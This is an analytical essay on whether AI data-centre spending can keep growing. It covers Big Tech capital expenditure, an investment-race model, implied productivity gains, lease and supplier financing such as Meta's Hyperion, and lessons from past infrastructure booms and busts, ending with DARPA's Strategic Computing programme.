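In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that their total for the year will be nearly three times the level of two years ago. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI, but AI accounts for nearly all of the recent growth.

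These companies can spend far more on AI than it earns because they also make money from advertising, online shopping and office software. Even so, their own cash is running short. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that in 2026 the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, will for the first time exceed their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in before it invests any. In 2020, the five had capital expenditure of only about $97 billion.

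The five have also committed to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases and energy, of which Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Shareholders have begun to object, and in late October fears about the spending helped erase $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes most of the big spenders.

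### Why each company overspends

Companies spend ahead of revenue partly because data centres take years to build, so a company that waits for customers before it orders capacity will have nothing to sell them. Chips and electricity are also scarce. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, points out in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that shortages lead companies to secure future capacity with long contracts, which can make them invest too much.

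Companies also spend ahead of revenue because of rivalry. If only a few companies will dominate AI, each has to consider what happens if it falls behind. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the build-out as this kind of contest.

Suppose two companies together spend X billion dollars on data centres, their combined revenue is 20√X billion dollars, and each receives a share of the revenue equal to its share of the spending. If they could agree on a budget, they would each spend $50 billion. Combined revenue would be $200 billion, and each would make a profit of $50 billion.

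That agreement would not last. If one company doubled its spending to $100 billion while the other kept its promise, combined revenue would rise to $245 billion. The bigger spender would take two-thirds, or $163 billion, and its profit would rise to $63 billion. About $18 billion of its extra revenue would come from its rival, whose profit would fall to $32 billion. The rival would then spend more too, and the race would stop only when neither could gain by changing its budget.

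| | Each company spends | Combined revenue | Profit for each | Profit for each if revenue is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed budget | $50 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion | zero |
| Race | $112.5 billion | $300 billion | $37.5 billion | −$37.5 billion |

Both companies would now be better off if both cut back, but either would earn less by cutting back alone. A company that returned to $50 billion while its rival stayed at $112.5 billion would earn only $28 billion. Racing also leaves both more exposed if revenue falls short. As the last column shows, if AI earns half of what they expected, companies that kept to the agreed budget break even, while companies that raced lose a third of what they spent.

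Rival companies spend even more if the larger spender wins more than a proportional share of the revenue. If spending twice as much as a rival brings 74 percent of the revenue instead of the proportional 67 percent, the two companies together spend $400 billion, four times the agreed budget, and make no profit.

Rungcharoenkitkul's model has more companies and includes debt and the stakes that companies hold in one another. With data from company accounts and published deals, it puts investment at about 1.5 times the socially efficient level, or about three times where demand is less elastic. The two-company example helps show why elasticity matters. When extra capacity adds little to total sales, a company builds mainly to take customers from its rival. If combined revenue grows with X to the power 0.3 instead of the square root of X, the race leads the companies to spend three times the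 agreed budget instead of 2.25 times.

*The AI investment race* describes several things that make a bust more likely or more damaging. Companies that commit money early to get a head start have less room to adjust if revenue disappoints. Debt makes a bust worse because AI hardware is specialised. A company that cannot pay its lenders has to sell its chips, and because few buyers outside the industry want them, the price falls for everyone. Larger booms therefore end in deeper busts, and one company's failure can spread to others, especially when a few firms finance most of the rest.

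*America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (Caixin Global, 2026) argues that private investors would normally underfund AI because it benefits many people who never pay for it, and that America's stock market bubble usefully corrects this. Nobody has measured those unpaid benefits well enough to settle whether this argument is stronger than the case that companies invest too much.

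The race between companies probably can't keep spending growing for long by itself, which matters more for the investment question than whether shareholders lose money. Rivalry raises spending to a higher level, after which further growth needs another cause. If rivalry multiplies spending by 1.5 to 3, the increase equals 5 to 14 months of growth at the past decade's rate of 2.5-fold a year.

### What the budgets imply about expected gains

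Companies might also be spending because they expect AI to become much more productive. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter try to measure that expectation by asking how large the productivity gain would have to be for the investment to break even.

In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α

where K is its capital (chips and data centres), z is its productivity and α is one-third. A company keeps buying capital until another dollar's worth would only just cover wear and the return that investors require. With this formula, the best amount of capital is proportional to z, so a company that expects its productivity to double will want twice as much capital.

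Wachter and Wachter start with the $155 billion that the five big spenders invested in 2022. They assume that a quarter of the capital wears out each year and that this investment just replaced it, which puts the original stock at $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, they expect the five to invest $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027, for which no company has published a formal forecast. If productivity rises by a factor g, that money has to cover

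620 × [0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × g] = 2,452

The first term covers replacing worn-out capital in the first year, the second covers enlarging the stock, and the third covers replacing worn-out capital in the next three years. The solution is g ≈ 2.7, so on this reading managers are acting as if the AI sector's productivity has risen 2.7-fold. Replacement also quickly becomes expensive. Only about $1,050 billion of the total enlarges the stock, while $1,400 billion replaces worn-out equipment.

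A single gain of this size would add about 5 percentage points to American economic growth between now and 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that a further 2.7-fold gain could arrive in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. If both arrive, they add 58 percentage points to growth by 2030, and AI makes up 39 percent of the economy. Wachter and Wachter call this the singularity scenario and give it a 25 percent chance. That figure follows from the two 50 percent chances, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty, so it isn't evidence of what companies believe.

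The budgets suggest that companies expect much less than some executives describe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its expected size in 2027. That would take three more 2.7-fold gains, and even the singularity scenario includes only two.

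Current spending is therefore weak evidence that companies expect superintelligence soon. It also doesn't show that they rule it out, because a company that expected superintelligence soon might be unable to get the chips or loans it needed to spend more.

Such an expectation would not be proof either. Wachter and Wachter stress that their method measures the gain managers believe has happened, and managers can be wrong together, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They also recognise that a race can raise spending above what any consistent set of beliefs would justify. To test how much this matters, they repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. The implied gain ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle.

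That check does not remove the problem, since a company that expects to take its rivals' customers has a reason to build even if AI gets no better. A rough correction combines the two models. If the race has inflated spending to 1.5 times the justified level, the implied productivity gain falls from 2.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. If the race has tripled spending, the gain is only about 1.2-fold. We can't tell from budgets alone whether companies are very confident in AI or very afraid of competitors. Wachter and Wachter note that the estimate could also be too low, because cautious managers may invest less than the technology justifies.

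### Borrowing against future rent

The next stage of the build-out will cost far more than the companies have in cash. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Investment in these projects would total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year.

Technology companies sell ordinary bonds to help pay for their part. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that bond sales by AI firms roughly tripled, from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025. But heavy borrowing can hurt a company's credit rating and share price, so many projects now use other arrangements. Under a lease, a developer builds and owns the data centre, and the technology company rents it. In a joint venture, the company and outside investors own it together.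 Private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors, often provide the debt. Securitisation turns the rent or loan payments from one or more projects into securities that many investors can buy.

These arrangements appeal to lenders because they do not require a direct bet on AI. A shareholder makes more money if AI becomes superintelligent, but a lender receives the same interest either way and mainly needs the tenant to keep paying rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have strong credit ratings, which make their promise to pay rent convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public ratings, so they get much of their computing through the big cloud companies and, as Van Nieuwerburgh puts it, rent those companies' creditworthiness.

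Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big cloud companies will need $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028 to expand their computing capacity. Outside investors would supply more than half of that, including about $800 billion from private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues find that private credit funds had lent AI-related firms about $200 billion by 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016.

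### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta's Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 gigawatts, shows how a company can build on a huge scale while adding little debt to its own accounts. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025, their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion toward a total cost of about $30 billion.

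That total is about $15 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power connections alone, so it probably leaves out most of the chips.

Debt covers about 90 percent of the cost, far more than a company like Meta would normally carry. The rating agency Standard & Poor's still rated the debt A+, only one notch below Meta's own rating. Meta is the sole tenant and has arranged five successive four-year leases, from 2029 until the debt matures in 2049. At each renewal, Meta can leave all or part of the site. The venture then sells what Meta vacates, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum were $20 billion and the sale price $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion.

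Lenders can therefore rely on Meta whether it stays or leaves. Meta will certainly have to honour either the later leases or the guarantee, but American accounting rules do not yet require it to record either as a liability. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the big cloud companies have about $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of which does not appear on their balance sheets.

Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow the money directly. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta pays it through higher rent. In return, Meta keeps its reported debt low, and investors can go on valuing it as a fast-growing software company. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this benefit far outweighs the extra interest.

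Arrangements like this increase the money available by bringing in investors who would never buy Meta's shares, but they don't create new income to repay them. If investors start to count these obligations as ordinary debt, much of the extra room to borrow will disappear.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

A company that sells chips or computing power can sell more by helping customers pay for them. The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's Google chips depended on such help. A separate company borrowed the money, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which gains from sales of these chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying.

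Epoch AI compares interest rates to show how much lenders value Broadcom's support. The largest group of protected lenders accepted 5.75 percent, while those who provided the last $4.5 billion without protection demanded 8.5 percent. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Google gave similar support to five data centre projects that borrowed another $15.2 billion to house Anthropic's computers.

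Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is a reasonable reading, since lenders had agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue surged. But Broadcom's guarantee may be hard to repeat at a much larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost nearly $700 billion, and if Broadcom protected the same share, it could owe up to about $580 billion. It isn't clear that lenders would trust one company to be able to pay that much.

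In a circular deal, the supplier also invests its own money in the customer. The BIS describes chip makers and cloud companies that buy shares in AI labs, which then commit to buying chips or computing power for years. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in revenue, although it supplied the cash itself. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $3 billion to make for a stake in the lab.

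This arrangement can work well if the lab later earns enough from its own customers. The chip maker has then accepted payment in shares and helped a good business grow sooner. But the sale looks like demand from outside the industry when it is not. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a large customer. The BIS adds that companies disclose little about these deals, and that more than one lender could be relying on the same asset as security.

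Circular deals can also support only limited growth. A supplier can finance its customers only with profits or borrowed money, and it still has to pay cash for factories, electricity and staff. That cash eventually has to come from someone outside these deals.

### Governments as a source of money

A government can pay for projects with no prospect of profit. The United States did so with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year.

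By that measure, private companies are already spending much more. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five big spenders' investment in 2026 equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, six times the peak share of either project, though some of that spending takes place abroad. A new programme as large as Apollo relative to GDP would cost about $126 billion a year today, which would add only about 15 percent to the five companies' combined spending.

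A government that believed its survival depended on AI could spend far more. In the Second World War, American military spending reached nearly 40 percent of GDP, which would now be more than $12 trillion a year. Without a comparable emergency, voters seem unlikely to accept anything close to that. Many governments also have little room to borrow. The BIS finds that advanced economies' deficits, excluding interest payments and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9 percent of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.1 percent over the two decades before.

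China may depend more on public money. Caixin Global argues that the country lacks a stock market as exuberant as America's and should use state funds and bank loans to build computing centres, even if some projects prove wasteful.

Governments can also help without paying for construction. American states already exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and a national government could guarantee loans, as Broadcom does. Guarantees cost nothing as long as borrowers repay their loans, so they may be politically easier than direct spending. In a bust, however, taxpayers would bear the losses.

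### How many more tenfold increases?

World output is about $120 trillion a year, roughly 145 times the five companies' 2026 spending of up to $828 billion. Their spending could therefore grow tenfold only a little more than twice before it equaled everything that people produce in a year. The table shows what each source could supply if companies could claim all of it.

| Source | Amount per year | Multiple of 2026 spending | Tenfold increases |
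|---|---|---|---|
| The five companies' operating cash flow | about $0.8 trillion | 1× | none |
| All bonds sold by non-financial companies | $3 trillion | 3.6× | 0.6 |
| An American programme on Apollo's scale | $0.13 trillion | 0.15× | none |
| American mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War | $12.6 trillion | 15× | 1.2 |
| All the pay of the world's workers | $50 trillion | 60× | 1.8 |
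| World output | $120 trillion | 145× | 2.2 |

Lenders could probably provide less than the table suggests, because it uses Aldasoro and colleagues' total for corporate bonds sold in 2025, and other businesses need most of that money. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that AI already accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, the kind that rating agencies consider relatively safe, and 87 percent of venture capital. Private credit would not add another tenfold increase either. Private credit funds had lent $200 billion to AI firms, which was 8 percent of their loans, so the whole market was worth only about $2.5 trillion, and most of that was already in use.

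Only AI's own earnings could plausibly pay for much more than one tenfold increase in spending on computing power. For those earnings to get close to $50 trillion, AI would have to do most of the work that people now do and bring in most of what they are paid for it. Investors and lenders can fund companies as they work toward that point, but their money can't replace revenue for long.

One tenfold increase is imaginable. It would raise spending to about $8 trillion a year, which is 7 percent of world output and more than a quarter of all investment worldwide. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the industry expects somewhat less, with global AI investment growing from $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. A second tenfold increase would require about 70 percent of today's world output, so it could happen only after the economy had grown much larger.

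The five companies' spending roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass $8 trillion around the start of 2030 and today's world output about four years later. Spending can therefore keep growing this fast for only a few more years unless AI makes the world much richer.

If chip prices kept falling for ten years at the rates given earlier, a single tenfold increase in spending would buy about 580 times as much compute. If the link between compute and time horizons also held, models that can now do week-long tasks would be able to do tasks about 18 times longer with fixed algorithms, or about four months of one person's work. If human researchers kept improving the algorithms, the tasks could be about 270 times longer, or more than five years of work. Either would still fall far short of the standard for superintelligence.

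## How did earlier infrastructure booms end?

Investors have funded build-outs on this scale before, usually well before demand for them developed. The best-known cases are American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, American railroads after the Civil War, electric power in the early twentieth century and telecommunications in the late 1990s. Investment fell by half or more at the end of all five booms, but most of the completed infrastructure stayed in use, often under new owners.

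### Five booms and their figures

| Boom | Rise | Peak share of GDP | Who paid | What ended it | Fall in investment | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American canals | about 1834–1840 | about 1% | State governments, with borrowed money | States lost their credit | Most new work stopped | Finished canals, until railroads took their traffic |
| British railways | 1843–1847 | 7.3% | Individual shareholders | High costs and low profits | 70% in three years | Nearly all the track |
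| American railroads | 1865–1872 | nearly 5% | Mostly bondholders | Panic of 1873 | About 80% in three years (miles built) | Nearly all of 70,000 miles |
| Electrification | about 1905–1930 | 1.1% (average) | Buyers of utility shares and bonds | The Depression | Over 80% in three years | Plants that lasted 40 to 50 years |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2000 | 1.2% | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers | Too much capacity, then no credit | About half | Fibre, most of it unused at first |
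| AI (projection) | from about 2023 | 3.6% (average) | Technology companies and, increasingly, lenders | | | |

The GDP shares are not strictly comparable. The British figure is the most reliable because *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives investment and GDP for every year. For American railroads, the historian Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026) puts peak spending at $400 million a year, or nearly 5 percent of GDP, while the investor Tunguz (2025) gives 6 percent for 1870. The telecommunications figure also comes from Tunguz. The electrification figure is Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1905 to 1925, so the share was probably higher in peak years. The canal figure is the roughest and assumes spending of about $14 million in 1840, when American GDP was around $1.6 billion.

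### When the lenders stopped

New York State built the Erie Canal for about $7 million and soon earned the money back in tolls. Other states copied it in the 1830s, mostly with borrowed money and often on routes with much less traffic. After financial crises in 1837 and 1839 they could no longer borrow, and by 1842 eight of them had stopped paying interest on their debts. The canals that did open then faced competition from railways. Origins' *How Public and Private Enterprise Have Built American Infrastructure* notes that nobody predicted that railways would supplant canals.

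American railroads depended on lenders even more. Ahamed reports that bonds paid for over three-quarters of their construction after the Civil War, and that the network doubled to 70,000 miles in seven years. Many lines duplicated one another or ran through thinly populated country. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a railroad from Lake Superior to the Pacific. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European investors whom American railroads relied on, and by early 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railroad money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their money at any time. In September, New York's largest banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. Within two years, a third of all American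 railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Builders laid about 7,500 miles of new line in 1872 but only about 1,600 in 1875.

Electric power grew more slowly and for longer. Its most famous failure was the group of utilities that Samuel Insull assembled in the 1920s. The group collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Power companies cut construction by more than 80 percent between 1930 and 1933, but it is hard to tell how much of that cut came from earlier overbuilding, because nearly every industry stopped investing in the Depression.

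### Britain's Railway Mania

British railway companies invested £4.8 million in 1843 and £43.9 million in 1847, nearly as much as the national government's budget. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Parliament had to approve each line because a railway needed the legal power to make landowners sell. In 1846 it approved 4,538 miles, more than twice the length of the 1843 network.

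To forecast demand, promoters hired "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already travelling along a route and estimated how much more traffic a railway would attract. This method worked well in the 1830s, when a new line competed mainly with roads and canals. It failed in the 1840s because the estimates left out other new railways competing for the same customers.

Odlyzko finds that railways cost about 50 percent more to build than planned, brought in 30 to 40 percent less revenue than forecast, and spent half of their revenue on running costs instead of the expected 40 percent. Official forecasts typically put the return at 7 percent.

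| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £11,700 | £7,600 |
| Yearly running costs | £4,700 | £3,800 |
| Yearly profit | £7,000 | £3,800 |
| Return | 7% | 2.5% |

British government bonds paid about 3 percent, with much less risk. In the 1830s, when forecast returns were 10 to 15 percent, the same mistakes would have left investors with 3.6 to 5.4 percent. Investors in the Mania had much less room for error, but many didn't realise it because they thought the traffic takers were too cautious.

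Revenue forecasts for individual railway lines could look sensible even when the lines could not all meet them. The lines that Parliament approved would have brought the network to nearly 12,000 miles. Railways earned about £2,500 a mile in 1845, and at that rate the larger network would have needed £30 million a year from customers who were then paying £6.1 million. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had all the information they needed to see this. Revenue per mile instead fell by more than a quarter in three years, and total revenue was still only £26.4 million in 1860. The AI equivalent would be several companies whose revenue forecasts are each plausible but include the same customers.

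Railway shares lost 64 percent of their value between 1845 and 1849. Charlotte Brontë's, once worth £120, fell to £20. Construction slowed much less abruptly, because a half-finished railway earns nothing and companies thought a small return was better than none. In 1850, with share prices near their lowest, companies still invested £13.1 million, as much as in 1845 and more than in any other year before the Mania.

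By 1852, Britain had 7,336 miles of railway, about 60 percent of what it would have had if companies had built every approved line. Passengers and manufacturers could use the whole network without repaying the shareholders' losses. Railway revenue doubled between 1848 and 1855. In the 1860s, Britain had another railway mania with about as much real investment as the first, although Odlyzko notes that it was considerably smaller relative to the economy.

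### The telecommunications bust

The telecommunications boom began after new technology and a 1996 law opened American markets to competition. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) write in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that forecasts of the industry's future were highly uncertain and turned out to be highly inaccurate. Telecom service companies raised their capital investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000.

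The most influential bad forecast was about internet traffic. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran a large part of the internet's main network, spread the idea that traffic doubled every 100 days. It did so for a short time in the mid-1990s, but then slowed to doubling roughly once a year. Doubling every 100 days means growth of about 12.5-fold a year, or 2,000-fold in three years, while doubling once a year means 8-fold growth in three years. After three years, a company that had built for the faster rate would have about 250 times the capacity it needed.

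Several companies were also building for the same traffic. A telecom consultant told Gerena, who wrote about the Washington-area industry for the Richmond Fed, that each company laid its fibre next to fibre another had laid the month before. Washington's mayor eventually banned further digging for a while.

By 2002, after the telecom boom, carriers were using less than 3 percent of their fibre. This figure overstates the waste. It made sense to lay spare strands, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibre in it. But there still was not enough revenue to pay for all the trenches.

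Equipment makers prolonged the boom by lending to their own customers. A new carrier that wanted $100 million of equipment but had little cash could borrow the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer recorded a $100 million sale, and its shareholders saw revenue grow, but it had received only a promise of payment. If the carrier failed, the manufacturer went unpaid and had only a claim on used equipment, at a time when other bankrupt carriers were selling theirs.

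Tunguz reports that Lucent, the largest North American manufacturer, committed $8.1 billion to such loans, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 of the new local carriers went bankrupt. One was Winstar, which had a $2 billion financing deal with Lucent. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had forced it into bankruptcy by breaking part of the deal. Chip companies that guarantee or finance their customers' purchases today face much the same risk, although some are far more profitable than Lucent was.

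Noam (2006) estimates that telecom companies worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion in debt and that their shares lost $4 trillion in value. Capital investment fell by half, and the industry did not stabilise until 2004.

The fibre stayed in the ground after the companies that laid it went bankrupt. A network that had cost $1 billion to build might sell for $100 million in bankruptcy, so its new owner could charge much less for bandwidth and still earn a normal return. Kshirsagar credits this fibre, much of it still in use, with making online shopping, video streaming and cloud computing possible. The original investors received hardly any of the resulting profit.

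### How large is the AI build-out by comparison?

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI build-out will average 3.6 percent of American GDP a year up to 2032, a larger share than any major American infrastructure boom took, including canals, railroads, electrification and telecommunications. But these averages cover periods of very different lengths. Railroads averaged 2.4 percent for a quarter of a century, which adds up to about twice as much, relative to the economy, as eight years at 3.6 percent.

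The British Mania is a closer match. Investment averaged 3.7 percent of GDP a year from 1844 to 1851, based on Odlyzko's investment figures. The projected AI build-out would be about as large but spread more evenly. It would also have to last longer. Apart from electrification, the earlier booms rose for four to seven years, and the AI boom is already about four years old.

### What an AI bust would leave behind

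Railway track and fibre-optic cable last for decades. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because they wear out under heavy use and better ones soon replace them. He concludes that a data centre full of old chips would be nearly worthless after a bust, so the public might not get the cheap infrastructure that earlier busts left behind.

One to three years seems too short for a chip's useful life. Lenders agreed to finance Anthropic's Google chips over five years, and an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. But even chips that last longer than three years would wear out much faster than railway track. If a quarter of the remaining chips wear out each year, 32 percent would be left after a four-year pause in spending. Track that lasts 40 years would lose about a tenth of its service life in the same time.

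The buildings and power connections would last much longer than the chips. They make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus. If that share holds across the whole build-out, spending on long-lived assets is only about 1.2 percent of GDP a year. By that measure, the AI build-out looks much more like electrification than like the Railway Mania. A company that took over an empty data centre with a working grid connection would save years of waiting, but it would still need to buy chips.

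Trained models would also survive, because software does not wear out. Anyone with enough chips can run a model whose developer has released its parameters. Kshirsagar suggests that these open models might be the useful remains of an AI bust, the equivalent of the unused fibre.

How much a pause would set AI back depends a good deal on algorithms. In the strict version of the investment question, algorithms stay fixed, so nothing would offset the loss as total computing capacity shrank by a quarter each year. In the broad version, human researchers would only have to improve algorithmic efficiency by a third each year to keep effective compute from falling. They have recently improved it about threefold a year, but with far more chips for experiments than they would have in a bust, and with salaries that a failing company could not pay.

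Similarly, engineers found ways to send many more signals down the same strand of fibre by changing the equipment at each end, so the cable became more useful with age.

A data centre also has a wider range of possible customers than a railway. A line between two small towns can carry only what those towns send, but a data centre that loses its programming customers can switch to drug research or bookkeeping the next day. Better models may also have uses that nobody has thought of yet. The capacity is therefore less likely to sit idle for long, but it may still not sell for a good price, because every other data centre can switch just as easily.

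Kshirsagar thinks AI companies might avoid the railroads' financial problems in another way. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and power companies could charge, and a railroad could not tell which farms were the most profitable. The big cloud companies face no such price limits, can see much of how customers use their models, and already sell competing software. They might therefore keep much more of the value AI creates. They could then repay their investors, but the public would gain less than it did from railroads. So far, competition between AI companies has worked against this, as when Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter.

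### How likely is a bust?

All five booms in the table ended in a sharp fall in investment, and the BIS notes that recessions followed the canal, British railway, 1920s and dotcom booms. The table may overstate how common such endings are, because people tend to remember investment booms for how they ended. A list of every large build-out would include some less dramatic ones. Van Nieuwerburgh puts spending on America's interstate highways at 1.6 percent of GDP from 1956 to 1973, a larger share than electrification or telecommunications, and no comparable crash followed. However, governments paid for the highways, so there were no lenders who could panic and stop lending.

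Britain also had an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) calls it wildly speculative but shows that it made money for its investors. Share prices collapsed, and for a few years the sceptics seemed right, but once the lines opened they attracted enough traffic to be profitable. That success misled investors in the 1840s, who saw falling share prices as another temporary setback. Someone watching only share prices would have had trouble telling which of the two manias would be profitable.

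The AI boom has one clear advantage over most of these booms, which is that its largest spenders needed little outside money until recently. Ahamed thinks this advantage is disappearing because they now borrow more. He also points to war in the Middle East, which has pushed up long-term interest rates and threatened a source of capital, much as the Franco-Prussian war did for American railroads. He thinks one of the original AI start-ups could run out of money and set off a panic like that of 1873.

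Earlier booms suggest that a large fall in AI investment is more likely than not at some point, particularly if spending stays near 3.6 percent of GDP until 2032 and much of it is borrowed. These booms are too few and too varied to support an exact probability, and they are little help in predicting when a fall would come. Critics of the Railway Mania warned investors well before share prices peaked, and lost credibility as prices kept rising.

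Investment could also fall without a general crash. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a shakeout in which some AI companies fail while the industry keeps growing, and another outcome in which AI makes its users more productive but earns its builders too little. In the second case, AI would keep spreading through the economy while spending on new data centres fell.

### Growth after a bust

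Cheaper chips would make up for part of any fall in spending. If each dollar kept buying 1.5 times as many operations as the year before, a company that cut its budget in half, as telecom companies did, would be buying as much compute as before in less than two years. It would take three years after a 70 percent cut, like that of the British railways, and about four after an 80 percent cut. But progress in chips might also slow, since sales pay for the research. Noam reports that telecom research withered after the crash.

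Suppose AI investment fell by 70 percent over three years and then resumed growing 2.5-fold a year. Spending would return to its old peak after another 16 months, when each dollar would buy almost six times as much compute as before the fall. Compute purchases would then be about three years behind where uninterrupted growth would have put them. Ahamed finds that the panic of 1873 set American railroads back by half a decade, after which investors returned for two more booms.

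British railways recovered less completely. Their track and revenue kept growing through the 1850s, but investment stayed at roughly £10 million a year, less than a quarter of its peak, and did not surge again for more than a decade, because the country already had its main lines and needed only to extend them. If AI investment followed the same pattern, it would be enough to put today's models to work across the economy, but it would severely slow progress toward superintelligence through investment. Ten years after the peak, companies would be buying about 13 times as much compute as at the peak, entirely because chips would be cheaper. If they had kept spending at the peak rate, they would be buying 58 times as much.

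## What paid for earlier growth in computing power?

AI researchers have seldom paid the full cost of improving the computers they use. Before 2012, governments funded much of AI research, and people who bought computers for other purposes paid for most of the engineering that made each generation of computers cheaper. AI companies have since taken on a growing share of the cost. Several of the earlier funders stopped or cut back their spending, and the results give some idea of how compute would grow if today's investors lost interest.

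### Strategic Computing

In 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, began a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the total cost at just over $1 billion. The programme's founders envisioned computers that would run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. DARPA planned to develop better chips, build faster computers from them and write AI software for those computers. Researchers would then use the results in a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a planning system for the navy.

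DARPA planned to spend $95 million on Strategic Computing in 1985 and $150 million in each later year, but the budget never reached that level. In December 1985, President Reagan signed a law that forced automatic cuts across the federal budget. He exempted military pay and his missile defence programme, so other defence research lost more. From 1985 to 1988, Strategic Computing had about $407 million, three-quarters of what DARPA had planned.

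The cuts hit new computer designs hardest. Their budget for 1986 fell from nearly $40 million in January to less than $25 million by August, and the teams working on the army vehicle and the navy system did not get the faster computers they had expected. These cuts had little to do with how well the research was going. The computer designers made up some of the loss with money from the missile defence programme, which the same government funded.

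The next cuts did reflect a judgement about AI. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut its spending on AI and robotics from $47 million that year to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz thought computers were still too slow for AI and that the algorithms would not scale. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers would not help.

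This is an early form of an objection to the strict version of the investment question. Schwartz was probably right about expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists and were central to DARPA's plan. He also began funding research on neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded, but computers at the time were far too slow to show what neural networks could do.

Strategic Computing produced some useful tools. By 1987, a navy planning system could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. Speech recognition met or exceeded the original goals, and software for planning military transport reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI. But DARPA had promised machine intelligence, and Congress was asking for results. The programme ended quietly in 1993.

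The government still bought fast computers, but AI was no longer the main goal. For 1992, the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across several agencies, mainly to work on difficult scientific problems.

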